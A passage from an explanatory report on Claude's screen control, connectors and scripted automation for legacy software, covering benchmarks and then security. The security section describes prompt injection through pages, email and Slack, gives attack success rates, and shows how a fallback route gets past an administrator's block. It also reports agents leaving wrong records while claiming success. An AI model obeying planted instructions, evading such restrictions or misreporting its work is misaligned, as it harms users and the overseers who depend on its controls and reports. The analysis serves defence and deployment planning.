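| Half | 79% | 10% |
| 90% | 95% | 63% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 96% |

A check that catches 90% of the errors helps about as much as making every action ten times as reliable. If the check adds three actions per invoice, Claude performs 600 actions instead of 480. The added actions mostly read data rather than write it, so an error in one does less harm.

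The weak point is *c*. If Claude misread an 8 as a 3 in the PDF, it may misread it again when it compares the two. Wu, Tao and Guo (2026), in *A Decade in a Day*, examined 581 runs in which an agent reported that it had finished but the saved file was wrong. In 416 of them, the agent had read the result back and still missed the problem or failed to fix it. These runs are all failures, so they don't show how often checking works.

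A check that doesn't repeat the original reading is therefore worth adding. The company could add up the 40 invoices separately and compare the sum with the total in the accounting program. That would catch most wrong amounts, as well as an invoice that Claude skipped or entered twice. It wouldn't catch a wrong supplier or date.

Skipped and repeated entries are a risk in this kind of work. UiPath, which sells automation software, analysed how agents fail on business tasks and found that they often lose their place in repetitive jobs. Claude should keep a list of the invoice numbers it has entered and check the program's own records before resuming after an interruption.

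### Results on business and professional software

*LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on whether 99.9% per action is realistic. It tested six agents on 28 Windows tasks, many of them in business and medical programs. Experts from those fields confirmed that 18 of the tasks were realistic. The agents worked only through the screen, with step-by-step instructions and a 15-minute limit.

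Most benchmarks record only whether an agent completed the task. Reintjes and colleagues also compared the files, database and application state before and after each run. An agent that gives up without changing a patient's record wastes some time, but saving half a change is worse because someone then has to repair the record and may not know that it is wrong.

| Model | Completed correctly | Failed without damage | Left a wrong result |
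| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 7.1% | 17.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.4% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.9% | 21.4% | 35.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 7.1% | 85.7% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.6% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

The last column includes wrong answers to lookups as well as wrong records. Opus 4.6 produced three wrong results and reported success each time. In one run, an agent added a patient to a dental program and returned a plausible record, but the insurance number in the database was 4212505 instead of 1234567890.

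If Claude failed on invoices as often as Opus 4.6 failed on these tasks, it would get about four of the 40 wrong, close to the result of a 99% success rate per action. The comparison is loose, since the tasks differ and each model tried each one only once. Newer models probably do better. GPT-5.4's result also looks more like a problem with the test software than a measure of the model. GPT-5.4 did best at screen control in the June study by Zhou and colleagues.

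Instructions mattered a good deal. When Reintjes and colleagues replaced the experts' instructions with ones a model had written from a screen recording, Opus 4.6 completed only 50.0% of the tasks. The share of wrong results stayed at 10.7%, so the additional failures were harmless. In the June study, exact steps barely raised the pass rate, but those tasks used well-known programs such as GIMP. A model's training data probably contains far less about a German dental program or a company's own stock-control system. UiPath reports that agents struggle with unlabelled icons in unfamiliar software. For the invoice job, writing out the twelve steps is probably worth the user's time.

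#### UI-CUBE and ProSoftArena

UiPath's benchmark, UI-CUBE, has 136 simple tasks, such as picking a date, and 90 complex ones. Fifty of the complex tasks involve copying data or repeating a procedure, and the other 40 use imitations of business applications such as SAP, Salesforce and Workday.

| | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 66.7% | 8.7% |
| OpenAI's computer-use preview | 70.3% | 10.4% |
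| UiPath's agent with GPT-5 | 84.8% | 17.4% |
| People new to the applications | 97.9% | 61.2% |

UiPath has an interest in the ranking because its own agent comes first. Its step limit also helps explain the gap between simple and complex tasks. UiPath stopped the agents after 50 steps, while people needed an average of 73 steps for the copying tasks and 75 for the business processes. Unless an agent found a shorter way, it ran out of steps on many of these tasks, and a 40-invoice job would be impossible under that limit.

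Screen resolution also had a large effect. Claude completed 89% of the simple tasks at 1024 × 768 pixels but only 37.5% on a 4K screen. The likely reason is oversized screenshots, which Anthropic names as the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. Old programs often have small, fixed-size windows, so a user may do better with a low screen resolution.

*ProSoftArena* (2026) tests agents on professional programs, including AutoCAD, SolidWorks, Photoshop and the engineering simulator ANSYS. Twelve experts helped write its 436 tasks. Most require a single operation, such as changing an image's brightness. Another 164 require a complete piece of work in one program, such as drawing a badminton court in AutoCAD. The best agent completed 24.4% of those. No agent completed any of the ten tasks that spanned several programs, which took people more than eight minutes on average.

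Several of these programs can be controlled by scripts, so ProSoftArena measures how hard professional software is to use through the screen, not how well agents do when the screen is the only option. Its results date from January 2026, and UI-CUBE tested even older models. On the easier OSWorld tasks, Claude's score has roughly doubled since Claude Sonnet 4. Neither ProSoftArena's page nor UI-CUBE's has results for the current models, so it is unclear how much of that progress carries over to AutoCAD or SAP.

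### Scripted automation

Companies automated old programs long before AI models could read a screen. In *robotic process automation* (RPA), a developer writes a script that repeats fixed actions in an application, such as clicking a button, typing the next value, and pressing Enter. The script doesn't interpret anything, so it is fast and does the same thing every time. But it is likely to break when a button moves or an unexpected window appears.

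Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, compared an RPA script with an AI agent on a real job. A doctor in Brazil had been downloading patients' breast-scan reports by hand from a laboratory's web portal, which had no link to her records system. The researchers built both tools to do this work and ran them on 69 patients, then again a week later.

| | RPA script | AI agent |
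| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct decisions about which reports to download | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

The script did better on every measure, and its results varied less between the two rounds. But the agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fairly old model. The portal also stayed the same throughout, so the comparison didn't test the main argument for agents, that they can adapt to a changed screen. The costs cover only running the two systems, not the developers' time to build and repair them.

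An old accounting program that nobody updates is nearly ideal for a script, because its windows never change. Writing the script is probably worth the work for 40 invoices every week, but may not be for a single batch of 40.

An agent can also write the script itself. In *AutoRPA* (2026), an agent explores a type of task and turns what it learns into reusable code. The exploration uses most of the resources, but it happens only once per type of task. The tests used phone apps and small web pages, not old Windows programs. Using this approach for the invoices, Claude would enter the first few through the screen, write a script for the rest and check the results.

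If a script puts the due date in the wrong field, it repeats the error in all 40 entries. This is worse than a mistake in one entry, but much easier to notice, because checking any entry will reveal it.

### Reading the accessibility tree

For many desktop programs, the operating system's accessibility tree is a partial substitute for an API. It is like the tree that browsers keep for web pages. An agent with access to it could fill in a box labelled "Invoice number" without working out where the box is on the screen.

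Anthropic describes the Accessibility permission that Claude Code needs on a Mac as letting Claude click, type and scroll, and doesn't mention access to the accessibility tree.

*Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what the accessibility tree adds. Its system lets an agent choose at every step between code and typed commands, the accessibility tree, and the screen. The agent can also mix them, for example by looking at a screenshot and then acting through the tree.

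When the agent requests the tree, it gets a shortened list in which every control has a reference. It can then send several actions in one call, including waiting steps such as "continue once this box is ticked". The reply lists what changed, so the agent often doesn't need to check the screen again. The software blocks an action if the reference no longer belongs to the same control, and blocks a click at screen coordinates if the arrangement of windows no longer matches the last screenshot.

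The researchers removed one part at a time to see what each contributed. These results are for GPT-5.4 on OSWorld:

| Setup | Score | Steps per task | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three routes | 65.6% | 28.6 | $2.52 |
| Without the accessibility tree | 62.8% | 33.3 | $2.82 |
| Without the screen | 66.1% | 32.2 | $2.45 |
| CUA Driver, an existing system with all three routes | 62.3% | 40.7 | $5.65 |

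Adding the tree raised the score by 2.8 points and cut the steps by 14%. Removing the screen made no clear difference to the score, which is surprising for a benchmark of desktop work. However, the agent could still edit files with code, which it might not be able to do with a closed accounting program.

The gains also held on the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0. With the new system, Claude Opus 5 fully completed 35.2% of them, at $22.67 per task. The official result for the same model with ordinary screen control is 31.4%, at $28.43 per task. The two results come from separate runs by different teams.

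GPT-5.4 used the tree for 80% of its desktop calls, while Claude Opus 5.5 used the screen for 94% of its calls. Claude still scored 2.9 points higher with the system than with CUA Driver, even though it relied little on the tree, the system's main addition. Anthropic might have to train Claude to use the tree before Claude users see the full benefit.

The larger problem for software without an API is that the accessibility tree may be incomplete, since it contains only what the application puts in it. Wang and colleagues describe gaps much like those on web pages, such as missing self-drawn controls and missing parts of long lists. Old programs with unusual controls are likely to have such gaps. When a remote desktop sends only a picture, the user's computer has no tree for the program inside it, so Claude has to work from pixels.

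### Interfaces generated for the agent

Wu and colleagues went further and had AI models build a new set of commands for each program. They first tested how much a program's interface matters by giving the same agents 255 tasks in six desktop applications and changing only the software release, from old to new. The agents used each release's *SDK*, or software development kit, which lets programmers control an application with code.

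Both models did better with the newest release than with the oldest in all six applications. In the mapping program QGIS, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 33% to 65%. One task was to make a map of countries shaded by the size of their economies, in equal steps. With the old release, the agent had to construct eleven ranges from low-level commands and failed after 33 turns. The new release has a single operation for this, and the agent succeeded in 11 turns.

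The researchers concluded that agents do better when they can easily find the available commands, when those commands match things a user would want done, and when they can read back what they changed. Newer releases had improved on the first two but often still had commands that set a value with no matching command to read it.

They then built a system called ANIS to generate commands with these qualities. It searches a running application for operations and has a model write a command for each. It keeps a command only if its effect remains after the file is saved and reopened. ANIS also adds commands for reading values back and later combines sequences that agents often use. Generating the commands took 17 to 36 hours per application.

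The final test covered 368 tasks in eight applications. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the agent's model, the results were:

| Interface | Tasks passed | Tokens per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The application's own SDK | 68.5% | 84,400 |
| CLI-Anything | 17.4% | 67,000 |
| ANIS, basic commands | 72.3% | 22,600 |
| ANIS, with combined commands | 74.5% | 21,200 |

A task counted as passed if any of three attempts succeeded, so these figures are higher than a user would see from a single try. Nearly all of CLI-Anything's failures were due to missing commands, and its commands also fell short in the June study. ANIS had gaps too, passing 77.4% of the tasks in the design program FreeCAD, against 96.8% for the SDK.

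When the researchers told the agent not to use the commands for reading values back, the basic version's pass rate fell from 72.3% to 60.3%. This is good evidence for checking each invoice, even though agents sometimes check and still get it wrong.

All eight applications already had an SDK, so the study shows that a model can turn an awkward programming interface into a better one. No one has yet tested whether a model can create one where none exists. ANIS could find some operations in an old accounting program without an API by reading its menus, but most of the other material it uses comes from inside the SDK.

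### Which programs are leaving the class

As developers add connectors, Claude has to use the screen for fewer programs. Anthropic introduced connectors for creative software in April 2026 and interactive connectors for full apps in November. Creative programs illustrate the change well, since the Claude Code documentation still lists design tools among the uses for screen control.

A program rarely moves from screen control to a connector all at once. Its first connector may cover only part of what the program can do, as with Microsoft 365, and Claude still needs the screen for the rest.

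Connectors appear first for software whose vendor has many customers and a reason to build one. A stock-control program with 30 users and no developer is unlikely to get one soon. As popular software gets connectors, Claude will increasingly use screen control for old, rare and poorly documented programs, which models have learned least about. Good scores on LibreOffice will then become less useful for predicting how well Claude does the work it does through the screen.

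### Old software in sensitive places

Much of this software is used in settings where Anthropic advises against screen control. Reintjes and colleagues list health care, public administration and accounting among the fields that still depend on legacy systems. Of the 18 tasks that experts confirmed as realistic, 12 come from dental or clinical software. The job that Schulz and colleagues automated also involved patients' medical reports.

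Screen control is most useful for programs that have no API, so a hospital or tax office with such a program has good reason to want it. Anthropic's advice, however, implies that they should not use it. On the Cowork help page, Anthropic tells users not to give screen control access to sensitive apps, such as those for banking, health care and government. At launch, VentureBeat reported that Anthropic also advised against using Cowork for work covered by US rules on health data, federal cloud systems or financial services.

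The invoice job falls in between. Entering a supplier's bill doesn't move money, but Anthropic also recommends against using Claude with apps that hold sensitive financial data, and a company's accounts may well count. A wrong bank account number in a supplier's record could later send a payment to the wrong place.

One way round the conflict is to keep Claude away from the real records. Reintjes and colleagues ran all their tests in isolated virtual machines, and a company could do the same with a copy of its program and invented data. Claude would work out the procedure there and write an RPA script, which staff would review and run on the real system without Claude. The script would lack an agent's ability to deal with surprises, so it should stop and alert a person whenever a window doesn't look as expected. The approach also requires a test copy, which an organisation with a 30-year-old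 program may not have.

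## Security and privacy on each route

Anthropic recommends connectors because they are fast and reliable. It doesn't give security as a reason, but connectors are probably safer than screen control in most respects. A connector limits Claude to a set of operations and leaves a clearer record, while screen control lets Claude use almost anything in an approved app. But a connector can reach more private data than a screenshot shows, and outsiders can plant instructions in the content Claude reads through either route.

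### What Claude can see

A connector returns the data Claude requests, within the limits the user has authorised. If Claude requests one Slack channel, the reply doesn't include the user's direct messages. When Claude controls the screen, it sees everything visible in the apps it can use. Anthropic warns that this can include sensitive documents and private information about other people. For example, when Claude opens an email program to find one message, it may also see the senders and subjects of twenty others.

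Claude Code reduces this exposure by hiding other apps' windows, and it leaves its own terminal window out of the screenshots. Anthropic still advises users to close sensitive files and apps before turning on screen control.

A connector exposes less data per request than screen control does, but it often gives Claude access to much more data overall. Someone who connects a mail account may let Claude search years of messages, almost none of which would appear on the screen during a task. The user also can't see what Claude is reading.

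Claude may have to sign in to an account during a task. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* describes how it can do this through the password manager 1Password, a feature in beta on macOS. Claude requests a login, the user approves it with a fingerprint or similar check, and 1Password fills it in without showing Claude the password. This works in the browser, but in a desktop program the user may have to sign in first, because Anthropic trains Claude to avoid entering sensitive data.

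### What Claude can do

If a calendar connector has no tool for deleting events, Claude can't delete one through it, even if it misunderstands the task. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a survey of research on AI agents, also point out that because a structured call specifies an operation and its arguments, the service can check who is calling, reject an invalid request and record what happened. They note, however, that a series of permitted calls can add up to something nobody would have permitted. For example, a company might be happy for Claude to send one email but not 500.

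Screen control has no such list, and Anthropic's help page warns that there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications". In an app where Claude has full control, it can use nearly every button the user can. Some apps also give it access to much more than their own windows. Anthropic warns that approving Finder, the Mac's file manager, lets Claude read or write any file, and that approving System Settings lets it change how the computer works. Claude Code shows these warnings in the permission prompt but doesn't block either app.

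Approving a harmless app can also have effects outside it. For example, a link in an email can open Chrome without the user's approval. Opening a link is sometimes enough to accept an invitation or cancel a subscription. A connector that can only read email would give Claude the link as text, and Claude would need another tool to open it.

Anthropic trains Claude to avoid risky operations such as transferring money or deleting files. It also tells users not to treat this training as a substitute for blocking sensitive apps.

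### Who can plant instructions

*Prompt injection* is text planted in a page, message or file to make a model follow someone else's instructions. It can work because the user's request and the material Claude reads are in the same context, so Claude has to judge which text to obey. The planted text can arrive in a screenshot or a connector's reply, and its author may be anyone whose text Claude reads, such as the owner of a website, the sender of an email or a guest in a Slack channel.

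A connector leaves out advertisements and other unrelated text that might appear around a message on the screen, but a single search through a connector can return messages from dozens of people. The amount of text by strangers that Claude reads probably depends more on the task than on the route.

The routes differ in how much harm Claude can do if it follows an instruction planted in the content it reads. If Claude has only a read-only connector, it can give the user a wrong or misleading answer but can't change anything. If screen control is also on, a planted instruction that arrives through the connector could lead Claude to act in a desktop app. Trying connectors first doesn't prevent this, because Claude can still use the screen.

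#### How often attacks succeed

Anthropic measures prompt injection in its system cards, the reports it publishes on new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview dates from April. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on that card, gives these success rates for attacks:

| Model | Screen control, single attempt | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, with safeguards |
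| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 80.41% | 7.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 55.41% | 4.05% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.43% | 0.68% | 0.00% |

The screen-control figures are for models using extended thinking, which means they reason for longer before acting. Without it, the two older models did slightly worse, at 20.0% and 14.4%.

The browser and screen figures in this table probably count different things, so they don't show that the browser is more dangerous than the screen. The screen figures count single attempts. The browser figures all correspond to whole numbers out of 148, so they probably count test cases, and an attacker may have had several attempts at each. The difference between models is much clearer, with Mythos Preview's rate on the screen about a fortieth of Opus 4.6's.

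The safeguards also cut the browser rate by more than 90% for both older models. The zero for Mythos Preview comes from 148 independent cases, so the true rate could still be as high as about 2% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

Low rates also add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability *a* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

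If attempts were independent, a success rate of 0.43% per attempt would give an attacker about a 35% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a rate of 17.8% would give an 86% chance in ten. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists one attack will often resist similar ones, and most users will rarely encounter an attack. But an attacker who can try many times still has much better odds than the single-attempt rate.

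Anthropic reported in July that Claude Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8 were in resisting prompt injection when coding, controlling a screen and using a browser. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes. However, in misuse tests without the safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

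None of these figures shows whether connectors are safer than the screen against prompt injection. The table of contents of one Anthropic system card has separate headings for coding, computer use and browser use but none for connectors, though some of the card's broader tests may include connectors. A fair comparison would plant instructions in a Slack message and have Claude read it once through the connector and once in the app.

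### Approvals, scanning and the stop key

The user approves whole apps for screen control but may have to approve individual tools for a connector, which allows finer control. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* explains that, by default, members can't give standing permission to connector tools that change data and have to approve them for each task. Read-only tools are exempt if the connector's developer has labelled them as such. Most custom connectors don't have these labels, so Claude has to ask before it reads data as well.

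A user who approves an email program for screen control approves reading, sending and deleting all at once, while with a connector the user would approve the tool for sending mail separately.

More approval requests aren't always better. If Claude asked before every click, few people would keep reading the requests. Zhu and Cai warn that people get used to approval requests and may agree without understanding them, especially if an agent presents its recommendation confidently. Requests can also be too technical or come after the important decision has been made.

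Cowork has an "Automatically approve" mode, in which Claude checks its own actions for safety and stops only when something needs the user's approval. Company members can use this mode unless an owner disables it. Most new tasks on Enterprise plans start with manual approval, but those in Chrome's Cowork side panel start in the automatic mode.

Users can also block apps in advance. Claude's requests to use a blocked app then fail automatically, without a prompt that a hurried user might accept. The desktop app has this blocklist, but the command-line version of Claude Code doesn't yet.

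While Claude controls the screen, Anthropic's software scans for signs of prompt injection. According to Anthropic, the software examines the model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text and pictures. In principle, this could reveal an attack that isn't obvious from Claude's reply. Anthropic's launch post doesn't give a detection rate, and the company describes the remaining risk of prompt injection in Cowork as "non-zero".

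The user is the last safeguard. On a Mac, Claude Code shows a notification when Claude takes control, and the user can press Esc in any app to stop Claude. The software intercepts the key press, so planted instructions can't make Claude use Esc to close a warning. The stop key helps only if someone is watching, and users may be slower to notice a mistake now that Claude can work in background windows while they do something else.

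### What happens to the screenshots

Citing Anthropic's setup guide for company accounts, Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Brings Claude Computer Use to Business Plans* that Claude's screenshots are saved with the chat. A screenshot taken for one click may therefore preserve a customer's address or a colleague's message long after the task is finished. Aubard (2026) adds in *Claude peut cliquer dans les applications du salarié* that Anthropic's system for checking actions can access the latest screenshot and keep its own copy. The same applies to Claude's browser tools, according to Anthropic's page on company plans.

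A reviewer needs the saved screenshots to make sense of a list of clicks. With connector calls, a company can keep a useful record while storing less private material.

Companies can stream Cowork's activity, including tool calls, file access and users' approval decisions, to their own security software. Anthropic cautions that this doesn't replace audit logging. When a session runs on an employee's computer, Cowork stores the conversation there. Administrators can't delete it centrally, but Enterprise administrators can retrieve a copy.

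### Uses that Anthropic advises against

Anthropic strongly advises against using screen control to:

- manage financial accounts or investments
- handle legal documents or contracts
- process medical or health information
- work in apps that contain other people's personal information.

Read literally, the last item would rule out much of the office work for which Anthropic promotes Cowork, because email, chat, calendars and customer databases all contain personal information about others. Anthropic may mean apps whose main purpose is to store such information, like a personnel system, but the help page doesn't make that distinction.

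Anthropic advises people not to let Claude manage financial accounts on the screen, but that advice doesn't necessarily rule out giving Claude financial data through a purpose-built link. On 5 November 2026, Anthropic began rolling out a feature that lets subscribers in the United States link their bank and investment accounts to Claude and ask about their balances and spending. The difference is reasonable because a link that only supplies balances can't make a payment, while on a bank's website Claude may be one click away from making one.

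### What administrators control

Screen control is off by default on Team and Enterprise plans, and only an owner can turn it on. On Enterprise plans, the owner can limit it to certain roles, while on Team plans the setting applies to everyone. Administrators can also restrict which apps Claude may use, for example by blocking a password manager.

IT staff can disable the feature on particular computers through their device-management software. According to Faisal, Anthropic warns that this won't stop someone who can change the app or the computer's settings.

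Some organisations can't enable screen control, including those with Anthropic's setup for US health-data rules, those that manage their own encryption keys, and schools with certain student-privacy settings. Anthropic enforces this limit for them but only recommends it to individual subscribers.

The browser has more permissive defaults. The built-in browser is on for Team plans, and for Enterprise plans unless an owner has turned it off. Claude in Chrome has its own switch, so an owner can enable either, both or neither.

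### Can the fallback undo a restriction?

Suppose a company removes its Slack connector because it doesn't want Claude to read staff messages. An employee then asks Claude to summarise a channel. Claude finds no connector and, following the published order, tries the browser next. If the employee is signed in to Slack there, Claude can read the channel. With screen control, it could do the same in Slack's desktop app.

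Claude would see only what the employee is allowed to see, but the company's restriction was on Claude, not the employee. If the company wanted to keep staff messages from reaching Anthropic's servers, a screenshot of the channel would defeat that purpose as much as a connector call would.

Zhu and Cai accept using structured calls where they are adequate and the screen where they aren't, provided the same policy and record-keeping apply to both. Otherwise, they write, "the fallback becomes a path around controls". This is a design argument rather than a test result, but it follows directly from how a fallback works. For example, a rule about Slack has to apply to its messages whether Claude reads them through a connector or on the screen.

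Anthropic meets this condition only in part. The two browser routes come closest. They have the same safety checks and the same blocklist for high-risk sites, and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls* describes a single list of allowed and blocked sites for both. Between the browser, the connectors and the screen, an administrator has to repeat the restriction:

| How Claude could still reach Slack | What the administrator has to do |
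| --- | --- |
| Slack's website, through either browser tool | Block the site on the browser list |
| Slack's desktop app | Block the app, or leave screen control off |
| Slack's website, in a screenshot of the employee's browser | Probably block the whole browser for screen control |
| Slack inside a remote desktop | Leave screen control off |

The last two rows follow from Faisal's report that the app lists for screen control don't cover Claude in Chrome, individual websites or remote desktops. An administrator who blocks the Slack app therefore hasn't blocked Slack's website.

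Other controls depend on the route too. Anthropic's *Block files and email by sensitivity label, now generally available* describes how a company can keep Claude from reading files and emails that carry certain Microsoft confidentiality labels. It lists the Microsoft 365 connector and Claude's add-ins for Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook, and describes the blocking as best-effort. It doesn't mention screen control, so a label may not stop Claude from reading a document in a screenshot if an employee has it open in Word. A company's limits on Cowork's network access don't apply to MCP servers or to Claude in Chrome.

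The default settings weaken the objection for the desktop, because Claude can't fall back on the screen until an owner enables screen control. They weaken it less for websites, because the built-in browser is usually on. Claude can use Slack there only if an employee signs in or shares an existing login, but an employee who wants the summary may well do so without knowing why the connector is missing.

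It would also help if Claude knew why Slack is unavailable, which the tool list doesn't show. If the list marked Slack as blocked, Claude could tell the employee and stop. That would prevent accidental workarounds, but it would still depend on Claude complying, so the company would also need to block Slack in the browser and on the desktop.
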